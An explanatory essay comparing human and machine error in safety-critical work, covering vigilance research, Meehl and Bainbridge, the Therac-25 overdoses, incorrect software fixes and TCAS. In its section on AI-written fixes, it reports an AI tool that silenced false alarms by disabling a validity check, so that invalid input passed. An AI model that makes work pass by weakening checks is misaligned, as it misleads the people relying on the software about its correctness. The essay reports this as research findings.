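# Whether AI systems can be trusted over human operators in error-prone technical work

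## How human and machine errors are measured and compared

Many technical systems, such as those in cockpits, power-station control rooms and radiotherapy wards, divide work between a computer and a human operator. The computer collects measurements and calculates far faster than a person could, while the operator monitors or controls the system and steps in when something goes wrong. Whoever designs or buys such a system has to decide whether the computer should advise the operator, overrule the operator or replace the operator altogether. The computer's speed isn't enough to decide this, because a machine that calculates much faster than its operator can still be less reliable. A single faulty sensor, or a situation its programmers never thought of, can lead it to a wrong answer, which it then acts on just as quickly.

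An operator's work includes monitoring and control. Monitoring means watching a system or a stream of data for rare signs of trouble, as a guard does with a bank of cameras. Control means acting on a system to keep it in a desired state or return it to one, as a pilot does when a gust tips the aircraft. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other, so a pilot who flies well by hand may still monitor an autopilot poorly.

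Capability is the hardest task a system can do at least some of the time, while reliability is how consistently it does a task correctly under the conditions in which people use it. A good demonstration can make a capable system look reliable even when it isn't. For example, a program that lands a simulated airliner in a storm on one attempt in five is remarkably capable but too unreliable for any airline to accept. For the same reason, researchers who test the reliability of language-model agents (programs that carry out a task in steps by using tools such as a command line) run each task several times instead of scoring one attempt. Authority is the power to make the final decision when the machine's output conflicts with the operator's judgment. A designer who assigns authority based on capability alone is assuming that the machine usually performs as well as it does at its best.

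Recurrence is the return of a failure after a fix, and it can happen in three ways. Suppose a furnace overheats and its maker changes the control software. The furnace may overheat again because the change missed the original fault or fixed it only under some conditions. A different fault, such as a sticking valve, may have the same effect. The new code may also contain an error that causes the overheating. The failure looks the same in each case, but an engineer needs to know the cause because a better patch can fix a surviving fault but won't fix a design in which any of a dozen faults can cause overheating.

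### Human error as a probability

Engineers usually express human error as a probability, calculated by dividing the number of times people got a task wrong by the number of opportunities they had to do so. If technicians open the wrong valve 3 times in 1,000 openings, the human error probability is 0.003. Human reliability analysis, the discipline that collects and applies such figures, developed largely around nuclear power. Its oldest method, the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP), dates from the 1960s, and many later methods use the same procedure. The analyst breaks a job into steps that either succeed or fail, takes a nominal error probability for each step from a table, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, time pressure, experience and the quality of the written instructions.

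*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) describes a simplified method from the US nuclear industry for estimating the probability of human error. It starts from 0.01 for a diagnosis (working out what is wrong) and 0.001 for an action (carrying out a known step). Extreme stress multiplies either figure by 5, and a highly complex situation multiplies it by 5 again. On these figures, a crew that normally misdiagnoses one fault in 100 would misdiagnose one in four under both conditions (0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.25).

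Such numbers are coarse and rest partly on expert judgement, because emergencies have happened too rarely for anyone to count the errors made in them. They still show that the human baseline (the error or accident rate of people doing the same task under comparable conditions) varies with the conditions. A machine with an error rate of 1 in 50 would be worse than the crew on the ordinary day and much better than the crew in the emergency, provided that the emergency didn't degrade the machine as well.

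A deeper objection, made by Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *TEAM-SimHRA*, is that the standard methods treat one operator at a time, whereas nuclear accidents come from crews. At Three Mile Island, the American plant whose reactor partly melted in 1979, the crew kept misreading the reactor's condition for nearly 138 minutes while contradictory readings accumulated. Multiplying individual error probabilities would not predict that, because each person's mistake reinforced the others'. The researchers' alternative, simulating the crew with language models, is less convincing than their objection. The models passed 43.5 percent of the checks for resemblance to the real event, and a hidden moderator steers the simulated crew back when it strays from a historically plausible course.

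New equipment also changes the errors operators make. In digital control rooms, operators work through menus and screens instead of rows of physical switches. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the move to these rooms coincided with a fall in the percentage of human-error incidents from 49 to 41. Digital control rooms have also brought mistakes that hardly existed before, such as mode confusion, where the operator gives a command that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. A baseline from the old control room may therefore be of little use for judging the new one.

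### The decline of attention on a long watch

Automation tends to enlarge the monitoring part of an operator's job, which psychologists have studied for longer than most other parts. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more blips as their watch went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published his best-known experiment in 1948.

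Mackworth's participants watched a 6-inch pointer move round a blank white dial, one step each second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate of these signals as 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. At either rate, no more than 1 percent of the pointer's movements were signals. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, with at least half of the decline occurring in the first 15 minutes and the decline complete after 20 to 35 minutes. People may also respond more slowly to the signals they do detect. *The vigilance decrement*,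 a history of this research, describes an early experiment in which response times lengthened over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

Mackworth also tested remedies. According to Shalev, a half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Performance did not change when participants were told that an aircraft on a second display had entered a danger zone and that they should expect more signals. In another condition, participants also had to listen for a telephone, which lowered their overall performance. After an hour they received the only call, in which they were urged to try harder, and their detections rose sharply.

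The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals, like Mackworth's jumping pointer, produced bigger losses, which he attributed to eye fatigue as well as failing attention. He harshly criticized the studies: none met his original criteria, most gave participants hardly any practice, and many averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline. Experiments over the following fifty years have continued to find the decline, but exact percentages for operators in general are less well supported.

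There is also a dispute about what declines. An observer can miss a signal because it no longer registers, or because the observer has become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Signal detection theory separates the two by using false alarms as well as hits. Sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of real signals that the observer reports, $F$ is the share of harmless events that the observer wrongly reports, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Take an invented observer who begins with 85 percent hits and 2 percent false alarms, and ends with 75 percent hits and 0.8 percent false alarms. The observer now misses many more signals, yet $d'$ is about 3.1 at both times. Only the willingness to report has changed.

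Much of the measured decline in vigilance seems to reflect growing caution. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews recent work in which growing caution and momentary lapses of attention predict the decline more dependably than lost sensitivity does. Teichner had doubted that signal detection analysis suits such experiments at all, because false alarms are often so rare that the estimate of sensitivity, $d'$, may be badly off. The cause matters in practice because caution should respond to instructions and incentives (the telephone call fits this reading), while a watcher who can no longer make out the signal needs a clearer display or a rest.

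People are more likely to miss a signal when signals are rare. In a laboratory search modelled on airport baggage screening, they missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when fewer than 1 percent did. So if a machine becomes ten times more reliable, its failures become ten times rarer, and the person monitoring it becomes more likely to miss each one. Keeping that person is worthwhile only if the machine's improvement outweighs the person's decline in accuracy, which should be measured rather than assumed.

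### Formulas against experts

Separate evidence on expert judgement also seems to favour the machine. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using information about a person to predict, for instance, whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in his or her head. In statistical prediction, which later writers often call "mechanical", someone feeds the information into a fixed formula or table. Meehl found that the formula did at least as well as the expert in the few comparisons then available. In a new preface written in 1996, partly reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he reported that the many studies since had overwhelmingly found the same.

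*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) found that, of 136 studies, 63 favoured the mechanical method, 65 showed similar performance and 8 favoured the expert. Neither the experts' training and experience nor the amount of data they had measurably affected the gap, although the experts did have more data than the formula in the 8 studies that favoured them. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental-health predictions, spanning 56 years of research, found a 13 percent gain in accuracy for statistical methods in its most stringent sample. Most of these formulas were simple by present standards. Their advantage lies largely in consistency, since a formula gives the same answer to the same inputs every time and an expert may not.

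"Usually match or beat" is the right summary of Grove's count, but in nearly half the studies the choice of method made little difference. There are two further reasons to be careful about applying the result to a control room.

Overall accuracy can conceal a trade between kinds of error. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covered rules that doctors use to decide whether a patient has a particular disease, and concluded that such rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". The rule did not both miss fewer diagnoses and clear more patients than the doctors in any comparison. It generally did better on one and worse on the other. A rule that sends every patient with chest pain to hospital, for example, would miss no heart attacks but would also clear no one, so it would not be better than a doctor. The review included few studies and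 covers a narrower field than Grove's, so it limits the general finding but does not overturn it.

Meehl described a formula that predicts, from long records, that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should overrule the formula, because it has no variable for broken legs. Meehl thought such cases were much rarer than experts like to believe, and warned that experts who look for them overrule the formula too often. These rare exceptions barely change the average result in a study of patients, but in a nuclear plant or an aircraft they may be the cases that kill people.

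### What automation leaves for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers often automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, which end up in the automatic system. They also can't automate what they can't specify, so they leave the operator the remaining tasks, which tend to be the difficult ones.

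Bainbridge argued that operators who run a process by hand every day maintain their skill and their feel for how the process responds, and that automation ends this daily practice. Operators still have to take over when the automatic system can't cope, which happens when conditions are abnormal and the job requires more skill than usual. They are therefore out of practice when they face the hardest version of the task, and they may have only minutes to find out what the machine has been doing. The rest of the time, their main duty is to watch, and Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the point that people can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens.

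Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer makes a decision because no operator could make it well enough or fast enough, the operator can't check the decision by making it again. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and so has authority largely in name. She also noted the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

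Bainbridge argued from examples, mostly in industrial process control, and did not measure error rates with and without automation. Her argument also doesn't show that manual operation is safer. Automation could prevent a hundred routine errors a year while making two rare emergencies harder to handle, and most people would accept that if the emergencies were survivable. Meehl and Bainbridge can both be right about the same plant, because Meehl's evidence concerns judgements on cases that resemble past ones, with the relevant facts already recorded, while Bainbridge was writing about the remaining cases and what happens to the people who have to deal with them.

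A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. An operator may follow a machine's wrong instruction even though other instruments contradict it, or miss a fault because no alarm has sounded. Unlike a decline in attention, automation bias can affect an operator who is alert and looking at the right screen. Researchers have measured it in several professions, including among radiologists reading mammograms.

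Many safety arguments multiply a machine's miss rate by its operator's, which is valid only if their misses are independent. If a machine misses 1 fault in 1,000 and an operator independently misses 1 in 10, the two together miss 1 in 10,000. Automation bias undermines this calculation. An operator who has come to rely on the machine and checks only what it flags catches none of the faults it misses, so the pair does no better than the machine alone.

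### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison of error rates needs the same tasks under the same conditions, and automation itself tends to destroy that sameness. Imagine 1,000 cases, 950 of them routine and 50 hard. Operators get 0.2 percent of the routine cases and 10 percent of the hard ones wrong. A machine now takes over the routine cases, gets 0.3 percent of them wrong and passes the hard ones to the operators. The yearly figures will show an error rate of 0.3 percent for the machine and 10 percent for the people, and a careless reader will conclude that the machine is more than thirty times better. On the only cases that both have handled, it is worse. (The figures are invented, but any machine that hands difficult cases back to a person can produce this pattern.)

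Comparisons also need to define error the same way for humans and machines. Machines often log every deviation automatically, whereas an operator's slip may leave no record unless it causes an incident, and operators notice and correct many of their own slips within seconds. Comparing logged deviations with reported incidents therefore makes the machine look worse than it is, while counting only accidents can make it look better than it is if a person nearby keeps catching its mistakes. The same time limits should apply to both, so that a correct answer given after a reactor has tripped counts as an error whether it comes from the operator or the machine.

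Comparisons of human and machine errors must account for severity as well as frequency. Suppose that operators make 10 errors per 1,000 jobs, each causing an hour's delay, while a machine makes one error that causes a 50-hour delay. The machine errs a tenth as often but causes five times the total delay. Irreversible errors need to be assessed separately, because averaging one death with many small delays hides the death, which matters far more.

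Finally, researchers have to decide whether to compare the machine with the operator, or an operator using the machine with an operator working alone. The second comparison is often more realistic, since few organisations remove the operator all at once. Results from one comparison don't always apply to the other. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* cautions that the studies it covers applied each rule on its own, and that doctors who use a rule to support their judgement may do better or worse than either the rule or the doctor alone.

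### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfectly matched comparison may be too short to reveal dangerous failures, because they are rare. A machine that has never failed in testing may not have run for long enough to fail. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much a clean record proves.

Let $p$ be the true probability of failure on each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The probability of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, one looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

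$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and $\ln 0.05$ is very nearly −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$. So $np \approx 3$, and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if a system has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error (2,995 by the exact equation). After 100 successes in 100 trials, the upper bound is still about 3 percent, so a machine that fails once in 34 attempts on average could plausibly have produced that result.

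About 300 trials without a failure would show that a machine beats the nominal human error rate of 0.01 for a diagnosis, and about 3,000 would show that it beats the nominal 0.001 for an action. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, so the tester then needs about 4,700 trials to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. Even a machine with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

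Testing alone can't show that the rarest disasters are rare enough. Certification rules for large airliners expect a catastrophic system failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers therefore have to rely on analysis of the design, which depends on their ability to foresee how it might fail.

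Independence between trials is the assumption most likely to fail. A thousand copies of one program given the same input will all get it right or all get it wrong, so they don't amount to a thousand trials. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards, or every copy of a system, at once. Human operators also share some mistakes because they share training and procedures, but they don't usually all make the same one at once. The trials must also resemble real use, so three thousand landings in calm weather can't show how well a system lands in storms.

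The trials must also be of the same machine. When engineers change the software after a failure, the clean record comes from a version that is no longer in use. They may have good grounds for carrying over part of that record if the change is small and they can show that it affects nothing else. Otherwise, they have to restart $n$ from zero.

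## The Therac-25 radiation machine and fixes that did not end the overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), took corrective action after the second accident and again after the fifth, but another overdose followed each time. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so how AECL wrote and tested the software remains partly unclear.

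### How software replaced the interlocks

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a beam to destroy tumours. The electrons went straight into the patient to treat shallow tumours, or hit a target that converted them into X-rays to treat deeper ones. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, the turntable held the target and a filter that evened out the beam but absorbed most of it, so the machine needed about 100 times as much beam current as in electron mode. In a third position, called field light, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to be off. The main hazard was that a beam with the current used for X-rays would reach the patient while the turntable was in the wrong position.

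AECL's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were adaptations of older models that could run without a computer. The computer made them easier to use, but they kept their hardware interlocks, circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and replaced many of these interlocks with software checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, and it included routines from both earlier machines. The same computer positioned the turntable, checked its position and switched on the beam, so one software fault could both create the hazard and disable the protection against it.

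AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no justification for the figure.

Operators had reasons to believe the machine over a patient who complained of burning. The machine stopped so often that they no longer worried when it did. A therapist at one clinic reported around 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual didn't explain. After a minor fault, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times in a row. One operator testified that her training had left her believing an overdose was virtually impossible because the machine had so many safety mechanisms. This is a clear case of automation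 bias, but AECL had given the operators little reason to doubt the machine.

### The first overdoses and the microswitch

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during electron treatment near her collarbone. She told the technician that the machine had burned her, and he or she replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical treatment is about 200 rads. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. The physicist asked AECL, the manufacturer, whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him that it could not, and the company made no changes.

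The second accident happened on 26 July in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed "P" to try again. This happened four more times before the machine required a full reset. A technician found nothing wrong, and the machine treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated the first patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose.

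AECL couldn't reproduce the failure but suspected one of three microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer as a three-bit code. A single broken connection could make the code ambiguous, and a locking plunger could extend even when the turntable was well out of position. AECL changed the design so that the code would still identify the position if one switch failed, and added a software check that the turntable was moving. It then told hospitals that, by its analysis, safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

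AECL had little evidence for that number. In its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Leveson and Turner suspect that it multiplied the failure probability of a microswitch by those of other interlocks, a calculation that again left out the software. If the old machine had, hypothetically, given an overdose in one treatment out of 10,000, the new rate would be one in a billion. Showing a rate that low through testing is as impractical as it is for the airliner standard.

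Others proposed better fixes at the time. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for this too, and also wanted dose-rate faults to force a full reset. AECL did not install the device, and only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip after treatment on a machine with the new microswitch design. The staff looked for many possible causes and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The new design probably didn't address the fault, but its claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude made the accident harder to recognise.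 The hospital's physicist later explained that this claim was one reason the staff had ruled out an overdose.

### The editing fault at Tyler

The cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an overdose are only enough to conclude that the rate is below about 1 in 170. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed it to "e" for electrons and switched on the beam. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second beam hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor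 was broken. He died from complications of the overdose five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said they told him they knew of no other overdoses. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm looked for one and didn't find it. The machine went back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, "Malfunction 54" appeared again, and the patient died within three weeks.

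Hager and the operator worked through what she had done until they could produce the error at will. The key was the speed of her typing. The fault worked as follows:

1. The operator entered "x", completed the prescription and moved the cursor to the command line. The software recorded that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry routine looked up the settings for an X-ray beam and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
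3. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line within those 8 seconds.
4. The software should have noticed the edit. It looked for edits during a delay routine that ran several times while the magnets moved, but only when a certain flag was on. The delay routine turned this flag off at the end of its first run, so the software missed any later edit.
5. Another part of the program read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings were still those for X-rays.

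The screen showed the corrected prescription, while the patient received a concentrated beam with far too much current. The beam also overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them they had to type quickly.

On 15 April, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or its dangers. For the permanent repair, AECL moved the instruction that turned off the flag so that it ran once all the magnets were in place. It also added a variable to show whether the cursor had left the command line. In September, AECL told the FDA that its planned changes improved safety "by many orders of magnitude".

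The Therac-20 had the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students used it, then stopped tripping for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that certain editing sequences set off the fault. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt and the fault had seemed only a nuisance. The older machine's good record was therefore weak evidence that its software would be safe without those circuits.

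### The counter at Yakima

The sixth accident took place at Yakima on 17 January 1987. The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command that should have returned it to the treatment position. The console displayed "beam ready". The patient should have received 86 rads in total that day and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April from complications related to the overdose.

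This time the fault was in a routine that ran several hundred times while the machine waited for setup to finish. On each pass, the routine added one to a variable called Class3. Another routine checked whether the turntable was in the right position, but only if Class3 was not zero.

Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. The overdose occurred because the operator gave the "set" command exactly when Class3 was zero. The software had recorded no position error, so it turned on the full beam while the turntable was still in the field-light position.

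If the command was equally likely to coincide with any pass, the Class3 counter would be at zero about once in 256 attempts. A tester would then need about 765 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. AECL fixed the fault by making the program set Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding one.

The Tyler repair could not have prevented the Yakima accident. It made the software detect late edits to a prescription, but the Yakima counter fault needed no edit and occurred after data entry had finished. Both faults produced a powerful beam with the turntable in the wrong place, and the machine still had no independent hardware to stop it. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident as well. If he was right, AECL's repair of a switch in the summer of 1985 left the cause of that accident in the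 software.

AECL's quality assurance manager maintained that the full set of changes planned after Tyler, which hospitals had not yet received, would have prevented the Yakima overdose. This is doubtful because the planned circuit to cut off the beam after one excessive pulse relied on the radiation-measuring chambers, and none of these was in the beam's path in the field-light position. The FDA judged the plan insufficient and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. In February 1987, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine.

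The final plan, issued in July, included the interlock, the shutdown circuit and the independent position sensor that the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software fault, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. This claim is much more modest than AECL's, and more credible. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in other systems, so they may not be independent.

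### How often conventional fixes go wrong

At Hamilton, AECL probably missed the original fault, and after Tyler a different fault also caused an overdose. Fixes can also introduce new faults. Failures have returned after fixes in driverless taxis and Go-playing programs too, but the rate of faulty fixes is easiest to study in conventional software, where developers record every change.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined a sample of fixes for faults that appeared after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The figure was 39 percent for concurrency faults, which depend on the timing of tasks running at the same time. Both Therac-25 faults were of this type. Unfamiliarity with the code was part of the problem, since developers who had never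 worked on the relevant files made 27 percent of the incorrect fixes.

The software researcher Capers Jones, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), gave a lower estimate. He estimated that roughly 7 percent of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20 percent in very complex and badly structured programs. His figure excludes fixes that are incorrect only because they leave part of the old fault in place. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines cases in which repairing a regression (a feature that stops working after a change) accidentally caused the next one.

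### Fixes written by AI

AI tools now write many software fixes. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for them, consists of 500 real problem reports from Python projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes a selection of the developers' tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined passing fixes from three AI tools. When they ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8 percent of these fixes failed. They then generated new tests to compare each fix with the human-written one, and 29.6 percent behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of the differing fixes by hand and judged 28.6 percent certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11 percent of the passing fixes were wrong.

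In one example, a mathematics program rejected valid points under a certain setting because a check for imaginary coordinates gave false alarms. The AI tool disabled the check under that setting. The false alarms stopped, but the program then accepted points it should have rejected.

AI tools also misdiagnose faults, as AECL probably did at Hamilton. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) tested language models on repairing regressions and attributed 44 percent of the failures to wrong diagnosis. In one case, the name of a test mentioned an unclosed input, so the model changed how the program closed its input, but the fault was in how the program handled its output.

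Better help with diagnosis doesn't necessarily prevent side effects. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) gave six models a tool that separates the unrelated edits in a faulty change. With the tool, all six repaired the target fault more often, but five also broke working features more often. Newer models seem to be improving, though unevenly. *TensorBench* (2026) measured how often an agent's changes to a programming framework broke at least one existing test. The rate fell from 27.1 percent for Claude 4.6 to 16.1 percent for Claude 4.7. For OpenAI's Codex, it rose from 28.1 percent in version 5.3 to 36.7 percent in 5.4, then fell to 23.6 percent in 5.5, even though each version completed more tasks than the last.

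Long projects give an agent more chances to damage its own work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models chains of up to 20 requests on the same code. Regressions were the most common new failure, at 31 percent. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where a previously passing test broke, the test belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. The agent could no longer see the conversation in which it had written the code for that request. In *SWE-CI* (2026), another test of long maintenance work, most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the projects, and only two did so in more than half.

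These figures need a human baseline, and the available comparisons give conflicting results. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed changes of all kinds that popular open-source projects accepted in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.68 percent of agents' changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced known bugs back to the changes that caused them and found that agents' contributions introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often. The difference may also depend on the agent. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers undid Claude Code's changes 32 percent less often than human changes,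 but undid OpenHands' changes 34 percent more often.

None of those three comparisons isolates fixes. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) compares AI and human fixes for the same problems, but only on security. The language model Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed new vulnerabilities, while the human developers introduced 12. Llama 3.3 is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. It isn't yet clear whether current agents' fixes are more likely to go wrong than people's.

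### Why repair usually pays

Most fixes do hold. Even at the top of the range that Yin and colleagues found, about three in four were not identified as incorrect. Nor does a faulty fix usually mean that repair is a losing game. Suppose that a program has $N$ faults and that a fraction $r$ of fixes go wrong, each leaving one more fault to repair. The total number of fixes needed is

$$N(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

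With 100 faults and $r = 0.2$, developers need 125 fixes instead of 100. The program still becomes more reliable, as long as $r$ stays well below 1 and the new faults are no worse than the old ones. The experiments in *TDAD* (2026) offer some reassurance about AI-written fixes, because the only fixes that broke something else were ones that had also failed to solve their problem. That result is for a single model, and other models may behave differently.

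Repairing software brings less benefit over time. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM modelled software failures as random events, with some faults causing trouble much more often than others. Most of the benefit came from removing a small number of frequent faults that users found early. Adams concluded that once a program had been in use long enough, the typical user was better off fixing most faults when they caused trouble than installing every fix in advance, because the fixes could introduce new errors.

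Waiting for trouble is sensible with software whose failures waste time or money, but unacceptable when a single failure can kill. When the editing fault occurred on the Therac-20, the interlocks blew a fuse, which someone could investigate. The Therac-25 at Tyler gave no such warning, and two patients received fatal overdoses before anyone found the fault.

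## Aircraft collision-avoidance systems that instruct or overrule the pilot

Airliners carry an independent safeguard of the kind the Therac-25 lacked. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has its own radio equipment and computer, so it can detect an approaching aircraft even when an air traffic controller has overlooked it. TCAS instructs the pilots to climb or descend but doesn't move the controls, so it protects them only if they follow the instruction.

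*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces TCAS to a series of mid-air collisions in the United States. One over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986. Congress then made TCAS compulsory. American airliners with more than 30 seats have had to carry it since the end of 1993, and a European requirement followed in 2000.

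### How TCAS II chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS II, the type that airliners use, sends radio signals to the transponders on nearby aircraft, and each transponder automatically replies with its aircraft's altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. The computer uses successive replies to calculate how fast the other aircraft is approaching and whether it is climbing or descending.

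Every second, the computer extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates the time left until the aircraft are closest, which is roughly the distance between them divided by their closing speed. If they are going to pass too close, it warns the crew in two stages. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account of a collision over Überlingen in 2002, gives the thresholds for flight above 20,000 feet. A traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft when 48 seconds are left, and a resolution advisory instructs them to climb or descend at 35 seconds.

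According to data recovered after that collision, the two aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart at the traffic advisory and closing at about 0.203 nautical miles per second, which left about 49 seconds (9.94 ÷ 0.203). At the resolution advisory they were 7.11 nautical miles apart, with about 35 seconds left.

TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend but never to turn. To choose between the two, the computer calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would take the aircraft, assuming that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then begins the manoeuvre gently. It selects the direction that gives more separation, and then the slowest rate that gives enough. The rate is usually 1,500 feet per minute, which a later advisory can raise to 2,500.

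When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio. Each sends the other a message that rules out one direction, so that if one crew gets "climb", the other gets "descend". If both units select clashing manoeuvres at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. Each crew hears only its own advisory, and a pilot who does the opposite is probably heading for the same altitude as the other pilot.

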